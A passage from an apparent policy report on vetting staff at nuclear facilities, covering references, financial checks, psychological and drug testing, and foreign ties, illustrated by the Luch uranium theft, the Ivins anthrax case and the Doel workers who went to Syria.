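References are easier to collect than to verify. The American rule excludes close relatives and members of the applicant's household as character referees, but an applicant can still suggest friends. The rule requires only a "best effort" on employment checks. If a former employer refuses to help or does not answer within three business days, the investigator must record this and obtain confirmation from at least one other source. A former colleague could satisfy this requirement by confirming that the applicant worked there, without knowing that the applicant had been dismissed for tampering with records.

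Time abroad creates a similar problem. When an applicant lacks seven years of credit history in the United States, the operator must document its attempts to obtain information from the other country, but it can meet that requirement even if every attempt fails. The reviewing official must still decide whether the remaining evidence is enough, and should not treat documented but failed attempts as a clean record. If letters go unanswered, the official would learn more by contacting the foreign employer more directly or holding a further interview about the missing years.

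Unfinished checks are especially risky once the person has started work, because managers have little reason to chase a missing reference for a colleague who is doing the job well, and temporary access can become permanent. The American rule prevents this for first-time applicants by withholding unescorted access until the official has evaluated everything. Someone returning after 31 to 365 days can have access for up to five business days before the employment check is complete. The operator can add another five if the delay is outside its control and it knows of nothing potentially disqualifying from the past five years. After that, it must withdraw access until the check is finished.

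The withdrawal does not count as a refusal, and if the check is favourable, the operator must remove the matter from the person's record. Managers can therefore enforce the deadline without harming someone whose former employer was slow to reply. The IAEA's draft has no comparable deadline for foreign nationals granted access by special decision because their records are unavailable. A State that allows such decisions should give each one an expiry date and name the official who must finish the checks before then.

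## Examining finances

Assessors examine a person's finances for two reasons. Someone who cannot pay their debts may accept a bribe or give in to a threat, and someone who lives far beyond their salary may already be taking payment. Assessors need different checks for each because heavy debts and secret income leave different evidence.

The IAEA's draft on trustworthiness programmes distinguishes financial problems from unexplained affluence. It classes financial problems linked to gambling or irresponsibility as aberrant behaviour, which may make someone easier to exploit but is more common than the signs of an insider adversary. It lists unexplained affluence among those more serious signs, along with concealed foreign contacts and attempts to enter areas without permission. The IAEA's 2020 guide on insiders also lists debts and wage cuts as pressures that could lead to a malicious act.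 An operator that assesses staff for these pressures may have caused some of them itself by cutting wages.

Neither text says how much debt is too much. Most national rules also set no fixed limit and leave the decision to an official, who looks at how the debt arose and what the person has done about it.

### What a credit check can find

At American commercial reactors, 10 CFR 73.56 requires the operator to evaluate the full credit history of anyone applying for unescorted access, including everything a national credit-reporting agency supplies about the applicant. The operator also looks for fraud, such as the misuse of a social security number, so the credit check also serves as an identity check. The rule sets no minimum credit score. The operator must repeat the evaluation as often as it repeats the criminal record check.

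A credit report lists loans, card balances, missed payments, debts passed to collectors and bankruptcies. It does not show savings, cash or gambling losses. The main American credit agencies stopped including tax debts in 2018, so an assessor has to look for those in public records or ask the applicant.

Credit reports are therefore a reasonable way to find financial distress but a poor way to find secret income, because an employee who sold information could use the money to clear overdue loans and so improve their credit report. To find unexplained wealth, an investigator has to compare what someone earns with what they own and spend, using bank records, property registers or a colleague's remark about an expensive car. This comparison is more intrusive than a credit check, and the wealth often has an innocent explanation, such as an inheritance or a well-paid spouse.

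Staff can fill some of the gaps themselves. The IAEA draft suggests that they report financial problems and bankruptcy, and that serious problems can trigger a new assessment. No agency records private loans, so an operator may learn of one only if the employee reports it. A private loan can matter more than a bank debt because the lender might ask for a favour instead of repayment.

### Guideline F

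Guideline F, the financial section of the American clearance directive, is the most detailed public standard for judging this information. It treats unpaid debt as a concern partly because a person who is short of money may break the law to get some. Under the guideline, living beyond one's means can also indicate poor self-control or an unwillingness to follow rules.

The guideline lists nine conditions that could raise a concern:

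- inability to pay debts
- unwillingness to pay them, whatever the person can afford
- a history of not meeting financial obligations
- dishonest practices such as embezzlement or expense fraud
- persistent overspending
- failure to file tax returns or pay income tax
- unexplained affluence
- borrowing to gamble or to pay gambling debts
- concealing gambling losses or the problems they cause

It then lists facts that can reduce the concern. The problem may be old and unlikely to recur. The person may have acted responsibly after a problem caused by something largely outside their control, such as illness, divorce or job loss. Credit counselling helps if there are clear signs that the debt is coming under control, and so does a genuine effort to repay. A person can also show that they have good grounds to dispute a debt, that they have made an arrangement with the tax authority and are keeping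 to it, or that unexplained money came from a legal source.

### Two debts of 40,000 dollars

Suppose that two technicians at a weapons site hold the same clearance, earn the same salary and each owe $40,000.

| | First technician | Second technician |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Emergency surgery | Two years of online betting |
| Credit report | A hospital bill passed to a debt collector | Four credit cards, with every minimum payment made on time |
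| Repayment | $500 a month under a written plan, with 14 payments made | Borrows on one card to pay another |
| Disclosure | Told the security office when the bill arrived | Denied having any gambling problem on the security questionnaire and hides the debt from a spouse |

The first technician should normally keep the clearance. The debt arose from an illness, and the technician has responded to it responsibly. Repaying the rest at $500 a month will take 80 months, but Guideline F does not require people to be free of debt. A blackmailer would also have little to use, since the employer already knows about the debt. The adjudicator might ask for proof of payment in a year's time.

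The second technician meets at least two of the guideline's conditions by borrowing to gamble and hiding the losses. The debt is likely to grow, and anyone who learns of it, such as a bookmaker or another gambler, could threaten to tell the spouse or the employer. The false answer on the questionnaire may count against the technician more than the debt. An adjudicator would probably suspend or refuse the clearance. The technician could later reapply with evidence of treatment for gambling, steady repayment and full disclosure.

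An automatic system based on credit reports could easily rank the risk from these two technicians in the wrong order, because the first technician's report shows a debt in collection and the second's shows no missed payment. Only an interview, or a close look at how fast the card balances are rising, would show which of them is the greater risk.

Both decisions could also change if the technicians behaved differently. If the first stopped paying and ignored the collector's letters, the illness would no longer excuse the debt. If the second had reported the gambling before anyone asked and had begun treatment, they would be harder to blackmail, and there would be a stronger case for keeping them in a less sensitive job while they recovered.

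### Leonid Smirnov and the Luch uranium

One of the first well-documented thefts of weapons-usable uranium began with money trouble. The thief, Leonid Smirnov, was a chemical engineer at the Luch Scientific Production Association, a nuclear research institute in Podolsk, south of Moscow. He weighed uranium enriched to 90 per cent, kept the accounts for it and issued it to research teams. Frontline's 1996 interview with him, *Yuri Smirnov* (the title has the wrong first name), is the fullest account of his motive.

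Before 1992 Smirnov had no savings, but his steady salary let him plan purchases months ahead. Then Russia freed its prices, and they rose much faster than wages. Smirnov told Frontline that he panicked when he couldn't afford furniture or clothes. He got the idea of stealing uranium from a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of it. He hoped to make $500 at most, about two years' salary, to replace his 40-year-old refrigerator and 30-year-old stove and repair his apartment.

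From May to September 1992, Smirnov repeatedly filled one or two small vials with uranium while his colleagues were out smoking, and carried them home. Each vial held up to 60 grams. Hobbs and Moran (2015), in *Insider Threats*, a handbook of case studies, put the number of removals at 25 to 30 over three and a half months. The institute wrote off losses of up to about 3 per cent as a normal result of processing. Smirnov worked carefully and lost less than that, so he could take about 1 per cent a month without causing a discrepancy in the accounts. The exits had no radiation detectors, and nobody searched bags.

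Smirnov kept the uranium in a jar on his balcony. He aimed for 1,200 grams, to match the newspaper story, but investigators later weighed 1,538. He had no buyer and planned to walk around Moscow dropping hints at the offices of Russian and foreign firms.

Police found Smirnov's uranium by accident while looking for other stolen goods. On 9 October 1992, the date given in The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material*, Smirnov went to Podolsk station with the uranium in lead-wrapped containers, planning to leave it in a luggage locker in Moscow. Some neighbours were waiting for the same train. Police suspected them of stealing batteries from the factory where they worked, and detained Smirnov along with them. Smirnov warned the officers what was in the containers before they could open them. According to *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, the police instead suspected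 Smirnov of stealing equipment from Luch. This may be partly true, because Mytsykov (1995), an aide to Russia's General Prosecutor, reported in *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security* that Smirnov had also stolen three storage containers. The court gave Smirnov three years' probation.

A financial check would probably not have caught Smirnov. Luch had hired Smirnov many years earlier, when the pay was good and stable. Russia had no credit bureaus in 1992, and Smirnov mentioned no debts that one could have recorded. Smirnov's hardship was real, but other staff shared it. An interviewee for PBS, the American public broadcaster, recalled 1992 and 1993 as a terrible time for everyone in the nuclear industry. An assessor who looked for falling real wages would have flagged most of the institute. Smirnov also never sold anything, so there was no unexplained wealth to notice.

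Bunn and Sagan use Smirnov's case in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* to show that a trusted employee can become a thief long after being hired. Camp concludes in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* that a two-person rule, a better security culture and stronger physical security would probably have exposed or prevented the theft. None of these measures would have required anyone to know about Smirnov's finances.

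Financial help might also have prevented the theft. Smirnov described stealing as a relief from stress, and a modest loan would have covered the refrigerator and the stove. But this is a convicted thief's own explanation, given four years later, and it may make the theft seem more excusable than it was. Smirnov also admitted not caring what a buyer would do with the uranium. The financial warning Luch's managers could have acted on was that pay had lost its value across the whole institute, and they could have responded by raising wages and tightening controls on everyone.

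### How often money is involved

Money is the most common motive in several collections of insider cases. *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a study for the US Department of Energy, examined 62 insider crimes. According to *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019), these came from other industries, and the motive was financial in 85 per cent of cases where insiders conspired with outsiders, 92 per cent where insiders conspired with each other and 68 per cent where they acted alone. Most of the remaining lone insiders were emotionally disturbed or angry with their employer. Theft and robbery were the most frequent crimes in the sample, so these high figures are not surprising, and they are weak evidence about the motives for sabotage.

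Espionage offers more cases. Taylor and Snow, in *Cold War Spies*, found that money was the main motive in 55.4 per cent of American cases during the Cold War. That figure includes people arrested before they were paid. PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, found that money declined as a motive after 1990.

How far money declined as a motive depends on how one counts. Schouten reports from PERSEREC's work that money alone motivated 47 per cent of spies from 1947 to 1979, 74 per cent in the 1980s and 7 per cent from 1990 to 2007. The Washington Times (2008) reported that 10 of the 37 spies since 1990 (27 per cent) acted solely or mainly for money, while 17 acted mainly out of ideology or loyalty to another country or cause. Washingtonian counted only one of the 37 (less than 3 per cent) as acting for money alone, so the 7 per cent figure probably refers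 to the smaller group of spies who had a single motive. On the broadest of these counts, money was still the main motive for about a quarter of recent spies, but an assessor who concentrated on it would miss the main motive of most of them.

These figures describe motives, and a person can want money without being in debt. *Treason 101*, an American guide to espionage, warns that many people who spy for money have emotional needs more pressing than their financial ones. Someone who sells secrets to feel important may have an excellent credit record. An operator therefore cannot use the share of spies who act for money to work out how many of them a credit check would have flagged.

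A credit check every five years would also usually miss a crisis that develops within months. In the PERSEREC research, financial problems and gambling were among the vulnerabilities of people who became spies, but for a third of the sample the trigger was a good or bad life event within the previous six to eight months.

Checks for unexplained wealth are limited because espionage usually pays badly. *Treason 101* tabulates the payments in 115 American cases. In 81 of them, about 70%, the spy received $10,000 or less, and 51 of those spies received nothing. Only 12 received $100,000 or more, usually over a long period. A modest lifestyle is therefore weak evidence of innocence, but the check is still worth making for the most sensitive jobs because the few highly paid spies were probably among the most damaging.

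Money trouble is also common among people who never steal anything. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, found in 2014 that about 35 per cent of Americans with a credit file had a debt in collection. Nuclear workers earn more than average, so the share among them is probably lower. But insider adversaries are so rare that almost everyone a debt check flags will be honest.

### Fairness and the fear of asking for help

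Most people with debts are honest, and a financial check can punish them for being poor. Cleaners and junior guards have less in savings than senior engineers, so they are more likely to miss a payment when a car breaks down or a child falls ill. The checks may also increase the risk of insider threats, because an employee who expects to lose access for being in debt has a good reason to hide the debt, avoid counselling and borrow privately, which leaves them more open to pressure.

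Defenders of the checks can answer that the rules already allow for misfortune. Guideline F is more lenient when debt resulted from illness or unemployment and the person then acted responsibly, and it gives credit for seeking counselling. The IAEA guide says operators may consider offering help to staff in financial difficulty. The IAEA draft adds that people who report their own problems should be protected from retaliation.

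This answers the first objection better than the second. The mitigating rules protect the technician with the hospital bill, but they still favour people who can afford a repayment plan. An adjudicator can correct for this by judging repayments relative to income, so that a cleaner who pays $40 a month is viewed as favourably as an engineer who pays $500.

Fear of asking for help is harder to remove because it is partly justified. The 2020 guide lets operators temporarily reduce the access of employees whose circumstances have changed. If a shift bonus depends on that access, reporting a debt could immediately make the debt harder to pay. An operator can protect the person's pay during a temporary restriction. It can also publish how many self-reports ended in a permanent loss of access, which gives staff a reason to come forward if the number is low.

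The operator can also offer debt counselling that is separate from vetting and promise not to pass on what staff say there. However, a counsellor may then learn of a serious risk and not report it. A narrow exception to this promise would cover most of the danger. The counsellor would report any case in which someone has threatened the employee or offered them money for access or information, and would tell every employee about this exception before their first conversation.

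## Assessing psychological fitness, health and substance use

Operators of nuclear sites may use health checks to find out whether someone is impaired today, whether an illness affects their judgement, or whether their personality or current stress makes a malicious act more likely. These questions are easy to confuse, and the same doctor may deal with all of them, but each requires different evidence.

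| What the operator wants to know | Example | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person impaired now? | A reactor operator arrives for a night shift after drinking | Breath test, observation by a supervisor |
| Does a condition affect their judgement? | A technician with untreated bipolar disorder stops sleeping and starts taking risks | Medical examination, clinical interview |
| Do personality or stress make a malicious act more likely? | A guard who lost a promotion talks about revenge | The person's conduct over time |

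Checks for impairment are worth having even if they never find a saboteur, who may be sober and healthy. A drunk operator can cause an accident without meaning any harm, and Schouten, a forensic psychiatrist, argues that careless or impaired insiders are probably more common at nuclear facilities than malicious ones and could do as much damage.

The IAEA's draft on trustworthiness programmes treats much of the assessment of psychological fitness, health and substance use as a safety matter. IAEA safety standards require power plants to have rules on medical and psychological fitness for duty, and the IAEA suggests that trustworthiness programmes use the results of these fitness assessments. The draft limits medical information to what is relevant to the job.

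### The written test and the interview

Under 10 CFR 73.56, anyone seeking unescorted access to an American commercial reactor needs a psychological assessment. The IAEA's example scheme reserves this assessment for the most sensitive jobs.

The assessment starts with a standardized written test. The rule does not specify which one, but the best known is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which has several hundred true-or-false statements. The scorer groups the answers into scales for tendencies such as depression, suspicion or disregard for rules, and compares each score with those of the general population. Other scales identify people who answer carelessly or exaggerate their virtues, which job applicants have an incentive to do.

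A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist must set a threshold for each scale in advance, which makes it harder to relax the standard for a favoured applicant. The July 2026 text on eCFR requires a clinical interview for applicants whose scores suggest a possible disturbance, and for people in jobs critical to safety or security whatever their scores.

The interview matters because a high score has many possible causes. Someone who scores high on suspicion may have a delusional illness or may just have been through a bitter lawsuit. If the psychologist finds signs of a medical condition, they consult medical staff, and the operator's reviewing official receives the results with a recommendation.

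Operators have not always given psychological tests properly. The NRC's *Improper Administration and Control of Psychological Tests* (1988) describes one operator that gave applicants only 414 of a test's 566 questions. People who answer fewer questions on a scale tend to score lower on it, so an applicant could wrongly score below a threshold meant for the full test.

Staff in critical jobs need a new psychological assessment within five years. Most others need one only if they go more than 365 days without access, so a mechanic could be assessed at 25 and retire at 65 without a second assessment. In the meantime, the operator depends on supervisors and colleagues to notice a change.

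The NRC's June 2026 proposal would drop the psychological assessment at reactors whose design alone prevents an attacker from causing a serious release of radiation. This follows the graded approach if the operator's analysis of the design is right.

### The Human Reliability Program

The US Department of Energy has a stricter scheme, the Human Reliability Program, for the most sensitive jobs at its nuclear sites. It covers people who have access to Category I material, work with nuclear explosives or know the weak points in how either is protected in transit. eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* gives the rules, 10 CFR Part 712, as they stood in July 2026.

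Members need a high-level security clearance and must renew their certification at least every 12 months. Each renewal requires a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation that includes drug and alcohol test results, and a check of the member's security file. Some members must also take a polygraph test, whose accuracy scientists dispute. If officials have any doubt about whether a member qualifies, they must decide against certification.

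The medical assessment covers eyesight, hearing, heart and neurological disease, medication, substance use and mental disorders. The employer must give the doctor and psychologist an analysis of the job before they begin. Poor colour vision, for example, matters for someone who connects coloured wires but not for someone who writes procedures.

A new member takes a written psychological test and has a semi-structured interview, in which the psychologist can follow up on answers. Members repeat both more often than staff at commercial reactors do.

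| Check | Commercial reactors | Human Reliability Program |
|---|---|---|
| Written psychological test | Before first access and after a gap of more than 365 days | On entry and at least every third year |
| Clinical interview | If test scores raise a concern, or if the job is critical | On entry and every year |
| Medical examination | Every two years for licensed reactor operators | Every year for all members |
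| Random drug and alcohol tests | Tests each year equal to at least half the number of covered staff | Each member at least once every 12 months |

Between reviews, members must also immediately tell the site's medical staff about any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment. After five or more consecutive days of sick leave, they must see the medical staff in person before returning to normal duties. They must not have used a hallucinogen in the past five years.

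The programme's legal basis may become less secure. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), published in May, adds expiry dates to a set of regulations, including Part 712, so that they lapse unless the department extends them. The department promised to withdraw the change if it received significant adverse comments. An expiry date may force a useful review of the rules, but a missed deadline could end mandatory checks on people who handle nuclear weapons.

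### Drug and alcohol testing

A separate regulation, 10 CFR Part 26, governs fitness for duty at commercial reactors. It covers fatigue as well as drugs and alcohol, and normally limits staff in key jobs to 16 hours of work in any 24-hour period and 72 hours in any seven days.

Operators test people before granting access, at random afterwards, and when someone shows signs of impairment. They also test after certain accidents and follow up on people who have broken the rules before. For a drug test, the person usually provides urine in private, and a certified laboratory analyses it. A doctor called a medical review officer then asks whether there is a legitimate explanation, such as a prescription, before a positive result counts as a violation. The person can ask a second laboratory to retest the sample.

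A positive urine test shows that someone has used a drug but not that they are impaired at work. A heavy cannabis user can test positive weeks after stopping. Breath tests for alcohol come much closer to measuring current impairment. Part 26 sets the limit at an alcohol concentration of 0.04 per cent, which falls to 0.03 after an hour on duty and 0.02 after two, because a low reading later in the shift implies a higher one on arrival. In the Human Reliability Program, a confirmed reading of 0.02 is enough for the supervisor to send someone home and bar them from sensitive duties for 24 hours.

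#### What the random testing rate means

The annual random testing rate at commercial reactors is 50 per cent, but fewer than half the staff are likely to be tested in a given year because the same person can be selected more than once. If every selection is independent, an employee has about a 39 per cent chance of at least one random test in a year and a 78 per cent chance over three years.

The NRC proposes to halve the random testing rate to 25 per cent for most of the operating companies' own employees. These employees' chance of being tested at least once would fall to about 22 per cent in a year and 53 per cent over three years. The rate would stay at 50 per cent for contractors, reactor operators, security staff and some supervisors.

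The NRC bases its case on about 35 years of test results. Contractors have tested positive two to three times as often as the operators' employees, and employees have rarely tried to cheat. These results are good evidence for testing contractors more, but weaker evidence that testing employees less is safe, since the current testing rate may be one reason so few employees test positive. The NRC could introduce the lower rate at some plants first and compare the results.

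#### What the results show

Operators send the NRC their test results for each calendar year before 1 March of the following year, according to eCFR. In the 2010s, typically fewer than 1 per cent of tests were positive. The true rate of drug use is probably higher, because applicants can stop using a drug before a test they know is coming, and some people cheat on tests.

Attempts to cheat make up 25 to 30 per cent of the drug testing violations that operators identify each year. Most involve a sample that did not come from the person's body, such as synthetic urine. Part 26 permanently bars anyone caught trying to cheat, whereas a first positive test can mean losing access for as little as 14 days. The difference makes sense for security, since someone who smuggles in a false sample has planned to deceive the operator.

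The NRC wants to let operators use saliva for every kind of drug test. A collector can watch someone give saliva without invading their privacy, which prevents most sample substitution and so would catch more people who try to cheat. But saliva tests might miss more people who last used a drug several days earlier, because many drugs leave saliva sooner than urine.

Laboratories also make mistakes. Each quarter, operators send them at least ten disguised samples with known contents, and every year these reveal unsatisfactory work, including failures to detect drugs. The proposal would keep this check but end the operators' annual audits of the laboratories, which government experts already inspect twice a year.

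Operators of small reactors may be the first to use newer testing methods. Pillsbury, an American law firm, describes a separate NRC proposal of May 2026 that would let operators of some very small reactors test hair or screen people for drugs and alcohol as they walk through an entrance. A positive result from either method would generally lead to a for-cause test rather than a penalty. This limit is sensible, especially for hair, which can show drug use from months earlier.

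### How well personality tests predict insider acts

Personality tests can help a clinician find serious mental illness, but there is little evidence that they can identify future insider adversaries. Too few people have attacked nuclear sites from within for researchers to compare their earlier scores with those of their colleagues. Schouten writes that tools for profiling malicious insiders have not yet been shown to work, and expects better results from combining several kinds of information.

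The evidence is better for ordinary misconduct. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2012) pooled studies of written honesty tests and found a corrected correlation of 0.32 with misbehaviour at work, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This would account for about a tenth of the differences in misbehaviour between people. The relationship was weaker when researchers measured misbehaviour from employers' records instead of employees' own admissions. Honesty tests also differ from the clinical tests used at reactors, and minor misconduct such as taking long lunches or stealing stationery is a poor guide to sabotage.

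Reliability programmes can miss severe disturbance too. Schouten describes research Abrams published in 1991 on the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, which then held 1,700 nuclear weapons. Just over a fifth of the base's 5,000 service members were certified under the military's nuclear reliability programme. Within one year, certified members committed two murders, a murder-suicide and a suicide.

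Four such acts among about 1,000 people is a lot, but Abrams chose them as examples of failure at a single base, so they do not show how often the programme fails. None was an attack on the weapons. The cases do show that certification did not guarantee that someone would be mentally fit even a few months later.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

The best-documented failure of this kind took place in a biological laboratory. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and at least 17 others fell ill. Investigators eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a leading anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

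Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the case. The Justice Department closed its investigation in 2010, naming Ivins as the sole attacker. A year later a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. Ivins's motive is also uncertain. Schouten suggests he wanted to restore his standing at the institute, impress colleagues, draw attention to the danger of biological attack and profit from a vaccine patent he partly owned.

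With a federal judge's permission, a panel of psychiatrists and other experts, including Schouten, studied Ivins's sealed medical records. In its report, *The Amerithrax Case* (2011), the panel found that Ivins already had a long history of psychological disturbance when the institute hired him around 1980. He had stalked women, broken into sorority houses and stolen a fellow scientist's laboratory notebook. In 2000, a year before the letters, he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman.

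The panel concluded that this history would have disqualified Ivins from his security clearance if officials had known about it. Ivins had signed forms that allowed the Army to see his psychiatric records, but nobody followed up. Some of the warnings were not confidential, including a 2000 email in which Ivins told a former colleague that he was having paranoid and delusional thoughts.

Before the attacks, the Army relied on security clearances and health questionnaires to screen staff who handled dangerous biological agents. It set up a formal reliability programme for them only afterwards. The new programme did not stop Ivins's access at first, and he kept it for several more years. He lost it after the investigation had focused on him and he had broken safety rules, which Schouten attributes to his declining mental and physical health.

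The decisive information about Ivins was already in the files of people who had treated him, so a better personality test might have made no difference. The case is therefore a stronger argument for reading the records that staff have agreed to release than for more testing. It does not justify excluding people because of a diagnosis, since many people take medication for depression or anxiety, as Ivins did, and almost none of them plan a poisoning. The grounds for refusing him access were his burglaries, stalking and threats.

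### The fear of seeking treatment

Ivins's records existed because he had sought help. Staff who fear for their jobs may hide health problems, just as they may hide debts, and if they also avoid doctors, the employer will have a sicker workforce.

There is good evidence from other jobs that strict medical rules can lead people to avoid care or hide health problems. *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss* (Hoffman et al., 2022) surveyed 3,765 American pilots. About 56 per cent had avoided health care in some way for fear of losing their medical certificate, and about 27 per cent had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire. The survey was voluntary, and pilots with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but even half these rates would be a serious problem.

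Soldiers report similar fears. *Combat Duty in Iraq and Afghanistan, Mental Health Problems, and Barriers to Care* (Hoge et al., 2004) found that half of those who screened positive for a mental disorder thought seeking help would harm their career. No more than 40 per cent had received professional help in the past year. Like pilots, nuclear workers can lose the right to do their job over a medical finding, though the share who fear or avoid seeking help may differ.

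Supporters of health checks reply that seeking treatment should count in a person's favour, and American clearance policy partly reflects this view. The section on psychological conditions in the directive that contains Guideline F bars officials from drawing a negative conclusion from counselling alone. It also counts willingness to follow treatment for a controllable condition as a mitigating factor.

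Refusals on these grounds are also very rare. According to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most American clearance checks, about 97,000 of 5.4 million clearance decisions from 2012 to 2020 involved psychological issues. Only 62 people were denied a clearance or lost one for that reason alone. The figure leaves out people who withdrew, waited months for an answer or never applied, but it suggests that staff greatly overestimate the risk to their clearance from seeing a counsellor.

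The Human Reliability Program offers less reassurance. A member who starts taking an antidepressant must report it at once, and the medical staff then decide whether to recommend temporary removal from sensitive work. Under the rules on eCFR, removal is a precaution and is not in itself a reason to cut someone's pay. Members can also ask for a medical evaluation. Those who complete an approved drug or alcohol programme can return, subject to three years of unannounced tests. But nothing in these provisions gives a member credit for coming forward early.

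How easily people can be encouraged to seek help also depends on the wider culture. Schouten notes that Western employers have only partly adopted this approach, and that it will be harder where people are less accepting of psychiatric treatment. In countries with a history of authoritarian rule, staff may also be reluctant to tell a supervisor that a colleague is in distress.

A narrower duty to report would remove some of the fear. Staff would have to report conditions and medicines that might affect their work, such as a drug that causes drowsiness, but not a few months of counselling after a bereavement. But this rule relies on the judgement of the person who is ill, and Ivins would probably have reported nothing.

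The employer can fill that gap by asking the person's clinician, with the person's consent, whether the patient has a condition that could impair their judgement or reliability. American clearance investigators already ask this question on a form, and request details only if the answer is yes. Most patients' details would stay private, and a counsellor who had heard about a plan to poison someone would have had a clear reason to answer yes.

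## Examining family, associates and foreign ties

An applicant can consent to a check of their own debts or health, but their parents, spouse and friends have usually agreed to nothing. Assessors look into these people anyway, because a relationship can create a risk in several ways:

- **Coercion:** someone threatens a relative to make the employee cooperate.
- **Recruitment:** a friend introduces the employee to a violent group or a foreign intelligence officer.
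- **Divided loyalty:** the employee wants to help another country or cause.
- **Conflict of interest:** the employee's work affects a relative's business, such as a supplier to the plant.
- **Collusion:** two cleared people who trust each other can get round a two-person rule.

Unlike the other risks, coercion can involve an employee who has done nothing wrong. In late 2015, police investigating the Paris attacks found hours of secretly filmed video of a senior official at Belgium's nuclear research centre in Mol. The video showed the official's movements between home and work, according to NDTV's *Brussels Attacks Stoke Fears About Security of Belgian Nuclear Facilities*. Belgian authorities speculated that the group might have planned to kidnap the official or a relative to get radioactive material, the Center for Public Integrity (2016) reported. The Belgian regulator doubted that kidnapping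 one person would get anyone into a nuclear site.

Vetting the official more thoroughly would not have reduced this danger, since almost everyone has someone they would want to protect. It would have been more useful to teach staff to report when someone was watching them, and to make sure no official could release material alone.

### What the IAEA asks about

The IAEA draft on trustworthiness programmes suggests collecting details of relatives, friends and colleagues, as well as travel history and any second nationality. Assessors may also ask relatives, friends and business associates about the applicant. Once someone has access, a State can require them to report a change of nationality, a new partner or anyone who moves in with them. A suspicious approach from an outsider can also lead to a new assessment.

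The draft's example of possible collusion is a marriage between two people with the same access authorization. Such a couple may be honest, and both can keep their access. A manager can avoid most of the risk by never assigning them as the only two people on a sensitive task.

Most of the draft's warning signs about relationships involve hiding or not reporting them. They include failing to report conflicts of interest, foreign travel, or contacts with foreign governments, armed forces or intelligence officials, and concealing contacts with foreign nationals. A technician who tells the security office about a dinner with a foreign diplomat has done what the rules require, but if the technician hides the dinner, the diplomat can threaten to reveal it. People also fail to report contacts because they forget or don't realise that a cousin's business partner counts, so an assessor should ask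 why before treating an omission as deceit.

Association or sympathy with criminal or terrorist groups is on the list whether or not the person reports it. Sympathy is much harder to judge than association, because it is an opinion and the draft does not define it. Under the draft, any behaviour by foreign staff that suggests "divided loyalty" should lead to another assessment. The draft does not define that term either, so a careless assessor could apply it to someone who supports their home country's football team.

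### Guideline B

Under Guideline B of the American clearance directive, which covers foreign influence, foreign contacts and interests are a concern if they divide a person's allegiance or expose the person to manipulation, pressure or coercion. Adjudicators should consider which country is involved, including whether it is known to target Americans for sensitive information and whether it is associated with a risk of terrorism.

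A foreign relative or friend is a concern under the guideline only if the contact creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation or pressure. The same test applies to anyone who shares the person's home, whatever their citizenship. Other concerns include substantial property or business interests abroad, unauthorized association with a foreign intelligence service, and failure to report a foreign association when required.

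Six kinds of fact can reduce a concern:

- The relationship, the country and the foreign person's position make it unlikely that the applicant will have to choose between foreign and American interests.
- The applicant feels little obligation to the foreign person or country, or has such deep ties in the United States that they would put American interests first.
- The contact is casual and infrequent.
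- The contact is part of US government business, or the agency has approved it.
- The applicant has promptly reported foreign contacts, requests and threats as required.
- The foreign property or business is too minor or routine to give anyone leverage.

A physicist at a weapons laboratory might make weekly calls to her parents in a country whose intelligence service puts pressure on emigrants' families. The calls are neither casual nor infrequent, and the country is the main source of concern. Her case would depend on how long she has lived in the United States, whether she has a spouse and children there, and whether she has reported her contacts. One adjudicator could approve her on those grounds, while another could refuse her without finding any fault in her conduct. Unlike a debtor, who can arrange a repayment plan, she can do little to improve her position.

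The physicist's risk depends mainly on what a foreign government might do to her parents. A colleague with no foreign relatives who accepted a trip paid for by a foreign state company and hid it would raise a concern about conduct as well as influence.

Under Guideline C of the directive, a second citizenship does not by itself disqualify an American. However, the government normally grants clearances only to US citizens, so this individual assessment applies only to people who already meet the citizenship requirement.

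### The Doel workers who went to Syria

Belgian security services completed a background check on Ilyass Boughalab in 2009, according to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. He then spent three years inspecting welds at the Doel nuclear power plant for a contractor, Vinçotte, and had access to the plant's most secure areas. He left for Syria in November 2012. The Brussels Times' *Sharia4Belgium* reported that Vinçotte said he had chosen to leave the company and that it was very pleased with his work. His access seems to have ended because he resigned, not because anyone had noticed a danger.

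In 2014 Boughalab was one of 46 defendants in the Antwerp trial of members of Sharia4Belgium, a radical Salafist group. (Salafism is a strict movement within Islam, and most of its followers are not violent.) During the trial it emerged that he had died in Syria that March.

Boughalab's family said that he radicalized after receiving his clearance. The dates are consistent with this. Sharia4Belgium did not exist until 2010, so a check in 2009 could not have found that he belonged to it. But he kept his access for more than two years while the group preached openly in Antwerp, and it is unclear when he joined. Nele Scheerlinck, the regulator's spokeswoman, told reporters that there was no reason to consider him a threat while he worked at the plant. The regulator had its own reputation to defend, but a contractor who praised his work evidently noticed nothing either.

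Less is known about the second man. Anchorage Daily News' *Belgium confronts alarming danger* (2016) reported that he also left Doel in 2012 and fought in the same brigade. A Belgian court convicted him of terrorism offences in 2014, and he left prison the following year. These details come from one researcher, Pieter Van Ostaeyen, who tracked Belgian jihadists. Nobody has established whether either man told other fighters about the plant. Operators can cancel passes and change door codes when staff leave, but former staff still remember the plant's layout.

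A third Doel employee, an engineer training to become a supervisor, is not known to have gone to Syria. The operator dismissed him in about 2012 after he admitted to being a radicalised Muslim, according to Worldcrunch's summary of a report in the Belgian newspaper *L'Echo*. A source at the plant cited his refusal to shake hands with a female superior as one sign of his radicalisation. Authorities confirmed only after he was dismissed that he was the brother-in-law of a jihadist fighting in Syria.

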